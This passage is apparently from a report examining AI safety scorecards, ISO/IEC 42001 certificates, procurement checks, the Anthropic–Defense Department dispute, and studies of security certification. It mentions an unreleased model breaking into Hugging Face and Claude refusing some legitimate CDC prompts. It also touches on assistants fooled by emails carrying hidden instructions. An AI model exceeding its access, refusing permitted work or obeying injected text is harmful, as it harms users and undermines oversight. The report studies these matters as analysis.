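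Anthropic and OpenAI took the first two places in all three audits. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the researchers read many of the same documents, and the Index took its indicators for safety frameworks, along with some of the evidence, from SaferAI. Lower rankings varied with what each audit scored. In Stelling and colleagues' study, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21% to 20%) because its framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models. On the Index, which also considers research and testing, Google DeepMind scored well above Meta.

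### What a good score can hide

Stelling and colleagues say they assessed whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can therefore score well even if its threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model or its auditor lacks the expertise to find problems.

Yes-or-no scores leave out even more detail. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though they believed the encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got the point for having outsiders test its models, and two of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers singled it out for covering the broadest range of risks. But when the institute asked about timing, OpenAI indicated that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The timing matters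 because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's unreleased model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

Companies may also break the promises that earned them points. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, but according to Stelling and colleagues, it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

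The Index has some evidence of decoupling, because its reviewers compared companies' whistleblowing policies with how the companies treat whistleblowers. They judged that the two didn't match at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta was the clearest case. Its policy was reasonable on paper, but it had enforced an agreement forbidding criticism of the company.

A score can also be too low, since a careful company that publishes little will score poorly. Checking whether a score is right requires evidence about the safeguards themselves, such as the tests in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by how much it costs an attacker to get past their safeguards.

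### Do scores encourage matching?

Companies that want to match features can use a scored list to see what outsiders will look for. If every item counts the same, a company has reason to start with the cheapest. In the White House study, joining a consortium counted as much as running an insider-threat programme. Stelling and colleagues also suggest specific improvements for every company on every criterion. They hope that companies will copy good practices from each other, but accept that public scores may also encourage promises made mainly for reputation.

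SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose, and G42 then came third in SaferAI's study, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Advice from risk management specialists may well have improved the framework, but it would also have helped G42 write one that suited the criteria, and the score doesn't distinguish between these effects.

The Index is harder to game because its reviewers choose their own weights, though this also makes it harder for a company to know why it got its grade. It can still be gamed. One of its indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and companies without a framework could get some credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference".

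There is little evidence that scores have changed what companies do. The scores in the White House study could not have influenced the conduct they measured, because the evidence dates from before they were published. Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working on their study, and both lost points on several criteria. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils responsible for safety with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

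On the Index, one company's grade rose between winter 2025 and summer 2026, four fell and three stayed the same. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all improved since the first edition in 2024. In that edition, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed and the other four companies got a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum's report as quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. However, new laws and more dangerous models gave the companies other reasons to improve, and the institute has since changed some of its indicators and reviewers.

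Scores have had a clearer effect on disclosure. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the Index's survey for the first time, giving the public new information. Five answered again in 2026, though xAI dropped out. The added disclosure is a benefit, but answering a survey is one of the easiest ways for a company to respond to being graded.

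The scores may influence companies more through pressure from other people than through the companies' own pride. Wang and colleagues mention a study of an older index that scores technology companies on respect for users' rights. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners useful information. Journalists can use scores too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the weakened promises in its headline, which embarrasses the companies and might make the next one hesitate to weaken its own. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades as a measure of how well suppliers govern themselves, but warned that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Buyers who skip the warning could easily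 treat a grade as just another item on a questionnaire.

A test of whether scoring encourages matching would have to compare scored practices with similar unscored ones, before and after the scores came out. Weight security would be a good place to start. The Future of Life Institute considers it critical but doesn't grade companies' spending on it, because companies rarely disclose that spending. If grades drive behaviour, companies should improve more slowly there than in graded areas.

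## Safety as a selling point: marketing claims and procurement checklists

An AI company can hire an auditor, pass an audit and advertise the result, which gives it more control than it has over a grade from an outside panel. Several have done this with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023.

### A certificate for managing AI

According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. These are all management tasks, so an auditor can confirm that a company has and follows a procedure for assessing risks without testing whether a model will give dangerous answers.

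AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its ISO certificate in November 2024. Cognizant (2024), an IT services company, and Anthropic (2025) followed within about two months. ServiceNow, a software company, announced its certificate almost a year after Anthropic (Elmer, 2025, *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*). Some of these companies also claimed to be early. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs to Achieve ISO* reports Anthropic's claim.

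| Company | Announcement | How it presented the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | "first major cloud service provider" to announce one |
| Cognizant | December 2024 | "First to Achieve" |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | "one of the first frontier AI labs" |
| ServiceNow | December 2025 | "proud to announce" |

Cognizant's headline is wrong as written, because AWS had announced its certificate a month earlier. Cognizant may have meant that it was first among companies of its kind. The claims by AWS and Anthropic are safer because each company claimed only to be early within a small group. Salesforce's headline, "Salesforce Earns First ISO 42001 Certification", could just mean that this was the company's first such certification.

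Being first is worth advertising only while other companies lack the certificate, and that advantage is disappearing. CEPA reports that Google and Microsoft also have certificates for parts of their business, and Oracle has them for several, from cloud AI services to software for clinical trials. A supplier without one may soon have to explain why, as in Spence's account of qualifications that everyone needs even though they teach nothing. The timing doesn't prove that these companies copied each other, because nobody could get certified before the standard existed. We'd expect a cluster of announcements in the following two years even if each company had decided independently.

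AWS and Cognizant announced their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue them, appeared in 2025. Early certificates can still have value. AWS's auditor, Schellman, is accredited by a US national board, according to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*. But buyers comparing an early certificate with a recent one can't assume that both auditors worked to the same requirements.

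A certificate may also cover only some of a company's services. AWS's original certificate covered Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Salesforce's covers Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI. A customer buying another service from either company has to check whether the certificate covers it. In November 2025, AWS passed a follow-up audit with "no findings", which reflects well on its procedures but doesn't show that its models made no mistakes that year.

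The companies' wording is mostly accurate. AWS tells customers that an independent party has confirmed it is "taking proactive steps to manage risks", and Anthropic cites validation of its "framework" for managing them. Neither claims that the auditor found its models safe. Readers may still infer this, and Salesforce's announcement, which calls the certificate "a big deal" for customers, does little to prevent it. In the invented hospital example, Supplier A could hold this certificate and still forward patient records to a fraudster.

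### Safety scores and false claims

Companies also advertise scores on safety tests, which at least concern the model's behavior, but it is hard to know what the scores measure. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, uses the term to mean presenting a general improvement in ability as an improvement in safety.

They collected dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They reduced each model's scores to a single number for general ability using the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. For each safety test, they then calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched their ranking by ability.

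On many safety tests, models ranked in nearly the same order as they did on general ability. These included a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and another of moral judgment. A developer could therefore raise its "safety" score by training a more capable model, without doing any safety work. Scores on tests of social bias didn't follow ability in this way. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models tended to be more dangerous.

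A safety score that correlates highly with ability can still be useful, because users are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason for the improvement. But if the score mostly tracks ability, a buyer can learn little from it about which of two equally capable models comes from the more careful company. The models in the study are now long out of date, and the correlations may be different for current ones, so the study's method is now more useful than its figures.

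A later study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot in which one person read the papers, and the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, which advertisements based on such papers are less likely to do.

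Regulators can act when a claim is false. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and other venues, of exaggerating what its scanners could detect. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The next month, the Commission announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias.

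Both companies had made claims about what their products did, which an investigator could compare with the evidence. It's much harder to act against a company that truthfully advertises a management certificate, even if most of its customers misunderstand what the certificate means. That gives a cautious marketing department a reason to advertise certificates rather than measured results.

### Following one question to its answer

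Buyers can ask for more information than a company advertises, usually through a procurement questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI questionnaire draws partly on ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that has already prepared for certification to that standard will have many of its answers ready.

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the developer of its assistant's underlying model manages AI risks under a recognized standard. If the model is Claude, the hospital can tick that box within a minute by looking up Anthropic in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. The *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has been online since 21 October 2025 and shows ISO/IEC 42001.

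To find out what the tick means, the hospital would have to get the certificate and see which services it covers. It could then ask for the auditor's report, which the supplier might not share and which would mostly be about procedures. The phrase "responsible, ethical, and effective use of AI" in the registry's text describes the standard's purpose, not something an auditor found at Anthropic. The hospital could read all of this and find nothing about emails that contain hidden instructions.

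The registry is still useful, because a supplier with thousands of customers can't let each of them audit it, and a small hospital couldn't afford to try. One shared answer that an outside auditor has partly checked is better than a thousand unchecked ones. The weakness is that the question covers only whether a process exists. The hospital would learn more by asking what share of fraudulent emails got past the assistant's defenses in the supplier's latest test, and who ran the test.

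A large enough buyer can do its own testing. Before the US Defense Department uses a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers test the model's security and compare its answers to realistic prompts with answers from other models and from people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The department also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to work on top secret projects. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes both the testing and the vetting in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department.

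Most federal agencies ask mainly for paperwork. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to require that the large language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies were to collect documents such as the supplier's acceptable use policy and model card as evidence. A model card can contain useful test results, but the supplier writes it.

The Defense Department asks its AI suppliers for fewer limits on use. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include a provision allowing "any lawful use". A supplier with excellent filters, a certificate and a long safety framework can still fail to qualify if it forbids a use that the law allows.

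### Does customer demand pay for safety work?

Safety staff at companies have often told researchers what helps them get a budget. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than developing AI products. "Responsible AI" is broader than safety and includes fairness, privacy and the ability to explain a model's decisions.

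To change that, staff offered ways to make the work easier, argued that it would protect profits and reputation in the long run, pointed to customers who were asking for it, or warned about the law. Customer demand seemed to help most when it was concrete. In two of the studies, work on explaining models' decisions got more support once colleagues could see that customers wanted it. A particular customer's request is a stronger argument than a general prediction that responsible companies will earn more trust, because refusing it might lose the company a sale this year.

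Appeals to reputation have a worse record. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harms. Another study found that companies chose only the ethical practices that suited their business. Many practitioners worried that arguments about profit led to superficial compliance.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found much the same in interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at US technology companies. They had little authority over products. They could get changes made by describing an ethical problem as a legal risk or a product defect, but problems that were neither were harder to fix. Even where they had set up standard procedures and tools, decoupling was common, and product decisions often went on as before.

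Customers therefore pay for some safety work, but mainly the kinds they notice. A bank that has to tell people why it refused them a loan will ask its supplier for explanations. It has much less reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same supplier's model to make a pathogen, since the bank wouldn't suffer more than anyone else. But outsiders sometimes care about things that developers neglect. One survey in the review found that the American public prioritized transparency, accountability and privacy more than AI practitioners did.

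The review also cites a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in their software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives found that organizations struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies, mostly because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of building an AI system. An organization that adopts such a guideline still has to work out what its engineers should do differently.

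The overall trend is better than these examples suggest. Before 2023, this work often depended on a few enthusiasts. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets. A policy that a company adopts to please customers may eventually change what its staff do. According to the same studies, documentation can become a formality, particularly when the team is short of time.

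All of this evidence depends heavily on what employees believe about their employers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Just nine included participants from Asia. Most of the research in the review concerns fairness or explainability rather than catastrophic misuse. An employee can see that a project got funding after a customer complained, but not whether it would have got funding anyway. Researchers could find out what buyers will pay for safety by offering them the same assistant at different prices, with and without a safeguard that had passed a test.

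### A customer that wanted fewer limits

In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on how the department could use Claude. Until then the restrictions had caused little trouble. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

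According to the court's order, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes it follow human intentions more reliably, monitoring that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker monitoring, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is only a contract term. Anthropic can't see what the department asks Claude to do and has no technical means of enforcing the policy. A buyer's checklist could list the same three layers for both versions and leave out most of this difference.

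Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the department that these two came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. This reasoning was closer to threat analysis than to feature matching, although Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

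At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. This was pressure for downward matching, but here the customer made the comparison with rivals and used it as a threat.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

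#### OpenAI's rival offer

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) said the deal had "more guardrails" than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. It listed three "red lines" to Anthropic's two, adding one against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also advertised a "multi-layered approach" in which OpenAI would run the model in the cloud with its own filters and involve security-cleared staff. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater".

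Counting red lines doesn't settle which agreement would have protected people better. OpenAI had a good point about enforcement, since it keeps control of its filters and can update them, whereas Anthropic had to trust the department to follow the usage policy. OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out.

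But OpenAI's contract forbids less than Anthropic wanted to. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted to forbid such uses even when they were legal. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so the government couldn't loosen the limits by changing those laws or policies later. On 2 March, OpenAI announced wording that also prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

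So the better agreement depends on which danger is more likely. OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage if officials break the rules, because the company may notice, while Anthropic's terms were stronger against harmful but lawful uses, though only if the department kept its word. Both descriptions of OpenAI's safeguards come from companies competing for the same customer, and the public can't inspect a classified system to check which is right.

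#### What the other suppliers accepted

On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks. DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, an American startup. According to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald, the department said all of them had accepted "any lawful use".

The seven companies had the same customer, the department, which had made the phrase compulsory in January. That explains the similarity between their agreements more simply than copying does. A supplier that accepted the phrase can still have other safeguards, and OpenAI's agreement also includes its filters and limits on surveillance. But a supplier with stricter terms was competing against seven that had accepted the department's condition.

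The department argues that a safeguard can endanger the people who rely on the product. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal in the middle of a military operation could get people killed. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company can decline military business but can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic answered that it had never tried to control individual operations and had offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

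#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a risk, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his senior officials had emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

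On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to treat a company as a risk if its restrictions might make a model shut down during an operation. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

The disagreement matters to any supplier considering similar limits. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for arguing in public, and a quieter company might have kept the same two restrictions and lost at most a contract. If the appeals court is right, the restrictions alone justified excluding the company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Few other customers could do that much damage to a supplier, so the case is a poor guide to how hospitals or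 banks will behave.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

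## Security certification and the number of controls: field studies

The Defense Department can test a model itself, but most software buyers have relied on certificates for decades. Researchers have studied how useful certificates and controls are by scanning certified websites, planting flaws in a test online shop and following thousands of hospitals for nine years. None of these studies covers AI developers, but they can show whether having a certificate or many controls is associated with better protection in a field where break-ins are common.

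Most studies of certification measure either whether certified companies were already safer or whether certification makes a company safer, but not both.

### Who chooses the auditor

Companies that sell software to American businesses often get a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines their controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria always cover security, and the company can add others, such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, so it is much stronger evidence. In both types, the company describes its own system and proposes the controls it thinks meet the criteria.

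ISO/IEC 27001 begins with something close to threat analysis. A company has to assess its risks, choose controls, and justify leaving out any of the standard's 93 reference controls. An auditor from a certification body checks this work and returns every year during the three years the certificate is valid. If the company does the assessment honestly, its controls should suit its own risks. But it can start from a template with typical risks already filled in, and a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which approach the company took.

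For both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who writes harsh reports may lose clients to a more lenient one. But a careless auditor can lose a licence or accreditation, and approval from a firm known for passing everyone would be worth little. There is surprisingly little evidence on how these pressures balance out for the two certificates, even though they are the best known.

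Sokol and Wang, in *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security*, describe a study by Hsu, Wang and Lu that found no evidence of a relationship between ISO 27001 certification and companies' performance. Certified companies could still have had fewer break-ins, because performance isn't a direct measure of security. *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, an Oxford study, concluded more generally that the value of complying with such standards isn't "measurable in any scientific, unambiguous or verifiable sense". The best direct tests are of two other kinds of certificate, which outsiders could check without the certified companies' permission.

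### A privacy seal that marked worse websites

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether the seal went to trustworthy sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check for spyware.

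| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. Most certified sites were fine, but a seal should raise a customer's trust only if good sites get it more often than bad ones do. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

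Edelman's explanation was that TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and that dishonest sites had more to gain from looking honest. He pointed out that a certifier earns a fee only when it approves a site. TRUSTe had reported revoking only two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any required a member to change its practices.

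The decline seems to have been gradual. TRUSTe had certified 28 sites by January 1998, and none later turned out to be untrustworthy. By January 2006 it listed 1,554 sites, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. This list includes less popular sites that weren't in the main comparison. Edelman suggested that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit because customers were slow to notice. However, he judged the sites in every year's list by their recent behaviour, so he would have missed any that had changed.

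Complex sites can fail an automated test in more ways than simple ones, which might have made TRUSTe's members look worse. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or email forms, TRUSTe's members still did worse, but by a smaller margin. SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe also measured different things. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still follow TRUSTe's rules if its privacy policy allowed that. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

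TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to get certified and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also disputed one of Edelman's four named examples, which it said had never been certified and was on its customer list only because of a database error. Two of the others had left the programme.

TRUSTe's account and Edelman's numbers could both be right. Suppose 8% of the sites that applied were untrustworthy and certification reformed a third of them. About 5.3% of the certified sites would still be untrustworthy, twice the rate among other sites, even though the programme had improved its members. A regulator might still want to keep the programme, although a customer choosing between two sites would be right to distrust the seal.

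In 1999 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done the checks in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

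BBBOnLine, which examined applicants in more detail, appears to have done better, but the evidence is limited. At the average rate, about 7 of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, so its advantage amounts to four websites. Edelman wrote that the result held among complex sites, but his estimate for those sites has the opposite sign, and neither estimate is statistically significant.

BBBOnLine's stricter checks also created a backlog. BBBOnLine later closed its privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined. If companies can choose their certifier, a strict one may struggle to stay in business.

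### Paying to pass a payment-card scan

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require every business that handles card data to meet a common security standard, PCI DSS. Most online shops prove that they comply by filling in a questionnaire and passing a quarterly remote scan. Only businesses with more than a million transactions a year may need an in-person audit.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 known flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and a shop would have to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The researchers bought or tried six scanning services. With each service, they fixed only the flaws it required them to fix and then requested another scan, repeating this until the shop passed.

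| Service | Advertised price | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws remaining when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

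All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. They all missed that it sent customers' login details without encryption. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could reach its database, but only two required a fix, although the industry's guidelines say a shop should fail automatically for this.

Price was a poor guide to strictness. Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's technology and gave the same results for a sixth of the price. The $250 service left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one. A shop that just wanted to pass had no reason to buy the strictest scan, which would have required the most repairs. Customers would also find it hard to compare the services because some forbid anyone to publish test results, which is why Rahaman and colleagues left out the services' names.

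Some of the failures reflect how hard it is to detect flaws. When the researchers tried four general website scanners on the flaws in the shop's own code that the card scanners had missed, those scanners found very few. Another six flaws, such as storing passwords in plain text, can't be seen from outside, so the industry relies on the shop's own answers about them. The best scanner also required a repair for a flaw that didn't exist, because it misinterpreted how the shop handled different currencies.

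The researchers then ran gentler tests on 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail. About half of the failing shops, though, had only one such flaw. The most common flaw by far, found on 63% of all the sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from other sites, which makes it easier for someone who takes over one of those sites to steal card numbers. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that the shops were certified, because banks require certification, and had no uncertified shops for comparison.

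Comparing the two parts of the study suggests that certification did some good. All six services made the test shop fix a database that had no password and close folders that any visitor could browse, and none of the 1,203 real shops had either flaw. Only one of the six noticed the missing script check, which was common on real sites. Shops may mostly fix what the scanners make them fix. Modern software prevents some of these flaws by default, which could also explain the pattern, but it seems unlikely that the scans were only for show.

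### When the standard itself has gaps

A company can pass an honest audit and still be easy to attack if the standard leaves something out. Auditors certified the American retailer Target under the payment-card standard in September 2013, and two months later thieves stole the details of 40 million cards.

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for such gaps by reading three US standards line by line. They assumed that an organisation would follow every word and do nothing more. They counted as a problem anything that could leave the organisation less secure than it should be, such as outdated advice or a task that the standard assigned to nobody.

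| Standard | What it protects | Controls | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | Federal tax information | 309 | 81 |
| PCI DSS | Payment-card data | 851 | 46 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | The electric grid | 79 | 21 |

Four experts who worked with these standards then assessed 49 of the 148 problems. They confirmed 36, considered 10 plausible and rejected 3. The researchers had chosen the most serious problems, so these proportions may not hold for the other 99.

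Some rules made security worse. The tax standard required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the passwords down. Two sections of the payment-card standard required extra checks only if a company had installed certain optional controls, which gave companies worried about fines a reason to leave those controls out. The researchers thought these two controls mattered little.

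The electric grid standard had by far the fewest controls, and Stevens and colleagues judged it the strongest. They judged the tax standard the weakest, though it had almost four times as many. The grid document is one of a set, and an expert who helped write the set said other documents fill some of its gaps. The comparison shows that a count of controls can rank standards in nearly the reverse order of experts' judgement. It can't show that a shorter standard is better, because the number of controls depends partly on how a standard's writers divide them up.

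Following a standard to the letter, with nothing added, is also the worst case. New York City's security staff, who helped with the tax standard, had extra safeguards against several of the problems. But all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists. The New York team spent about four months preparing for its last audit. After the study, the card industry's council adopted one recommendation for the next version of its standard, extending protection from the part of a network that holds card data to the whole network.

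### What organisations add, and why

If standards leave gaps, the measures an organisation adds voluntarily may be better evidence of how it chooses safeguards. In *Above and Beyond* (2022), Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues surveyed 40 people who worked with security standards in American hospitals, schools, government and business. Only 10 thought complying was enough to protect their organisation from most threats. All but three said their organisation did more than it had to, and together they listed 300 extra measures, an average of seven or eight per person.

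The most common reason for adopting new measures was an earlier incident, which 21 of the 40 mentioned although the survey hadn't asked about one. The measures weren't always a response to a real threat. Some organisations adopted measures that had little to do with the incident, and three people said that new measures showed the rest of the organisation that the security team was acting.

Sixteen people said their organisation relied heavily on outside experts or on marketing. Five complained that executives chose products without asking technical staff. One described buying intelligence about new threats as a way for executives to "check the block".

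Examples from the survey also show why it is misleading to count security measures. One organisation spent a six-figure sum on systems to detect intruders and left them in storage. Another had a programme for reporting flaws that hardly anyone knew about, while a third had a similar programme that found more than 100 flaws. All three could claim a security measure on a questionnaire.

Still, 30 of the 40 thought the extra measures had been valuable. They were happiest with those that needed little attention once installed, such as requiring a second device to confirm a login. But the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and people who volunteer for a survey about going beyond the rules probably work for organisations that do so. Satisfaction also isn't evidence of fewer break-ins. To find that evidence, researchers need to follow many organisations over time.

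### Hospitals that put up the sign

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied security technology and breaches at more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*. The hospitals reported 938 breaches in those nine years, so in a typical year only about one hospital in fifty had one. The researchers found no direct effect of having more security technology on breaches, although they had expected it to reduce them.

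They then used a statistical method to group hospitals by how their chances of a breach changed over time, and two groups fit the data best. Security investments eventually reduced breaches in one group but didn't help in the other. Hospitals in the second group tended to be smaller and older and to belong to smaller chains. They were also more likely to be for-profit or religious, and less likely to do teaching or research.

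The researchers called the first group substantive adopters, which built technology into their daily work. They called the second group symbolic adopters, which acquired technology mainly to look like proper hospitals. This is the idea of decoupling again, and the University of Notre Dame's *Greater IT Security Does Not Equal Fewer Cyberattacks for Hospitals, Study Shows* presents the finding in these terms.

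The labels are an interpretation, however. Nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the technology, and Angst and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure symbolic adoption directly. They also identified the groups partly from the breaches that the groups were supposed to explain. A small, old hospital might get less from its security technology because it couldn't afford skilled staff, even if it sincerely wanted to protect its patients.

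Emily Block, one of the researchers, said in the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018) that hospitals that adopted security measures symbolically had fewer breaches than those that adopted them seriously. She compared the symbolic adopters to people who buy a burglar alarm for the sticker and never turn it on. According to the article's title, integrating security pays off in the long run, so the symbolic adopters' advantage may have been temporary.

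Displaying a safeguard could itself deter some attackers. Angst and colleagues cite interviews in which burglars said that alarm signs put them off, and a hacker who believes a hospital is well defended might also try somewhere else. This benefit would last only until attackers learned to check whether the safeguard worked, and it would not extend to attackers who test thousands of systems automatically, since they never see what a hospital displays.

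The groups also differed in size. Larger hospitals hold more records and have more staff who can make mistakes, so they might have more breaches even if they are better protected.

### Why more controls can go with more breaches

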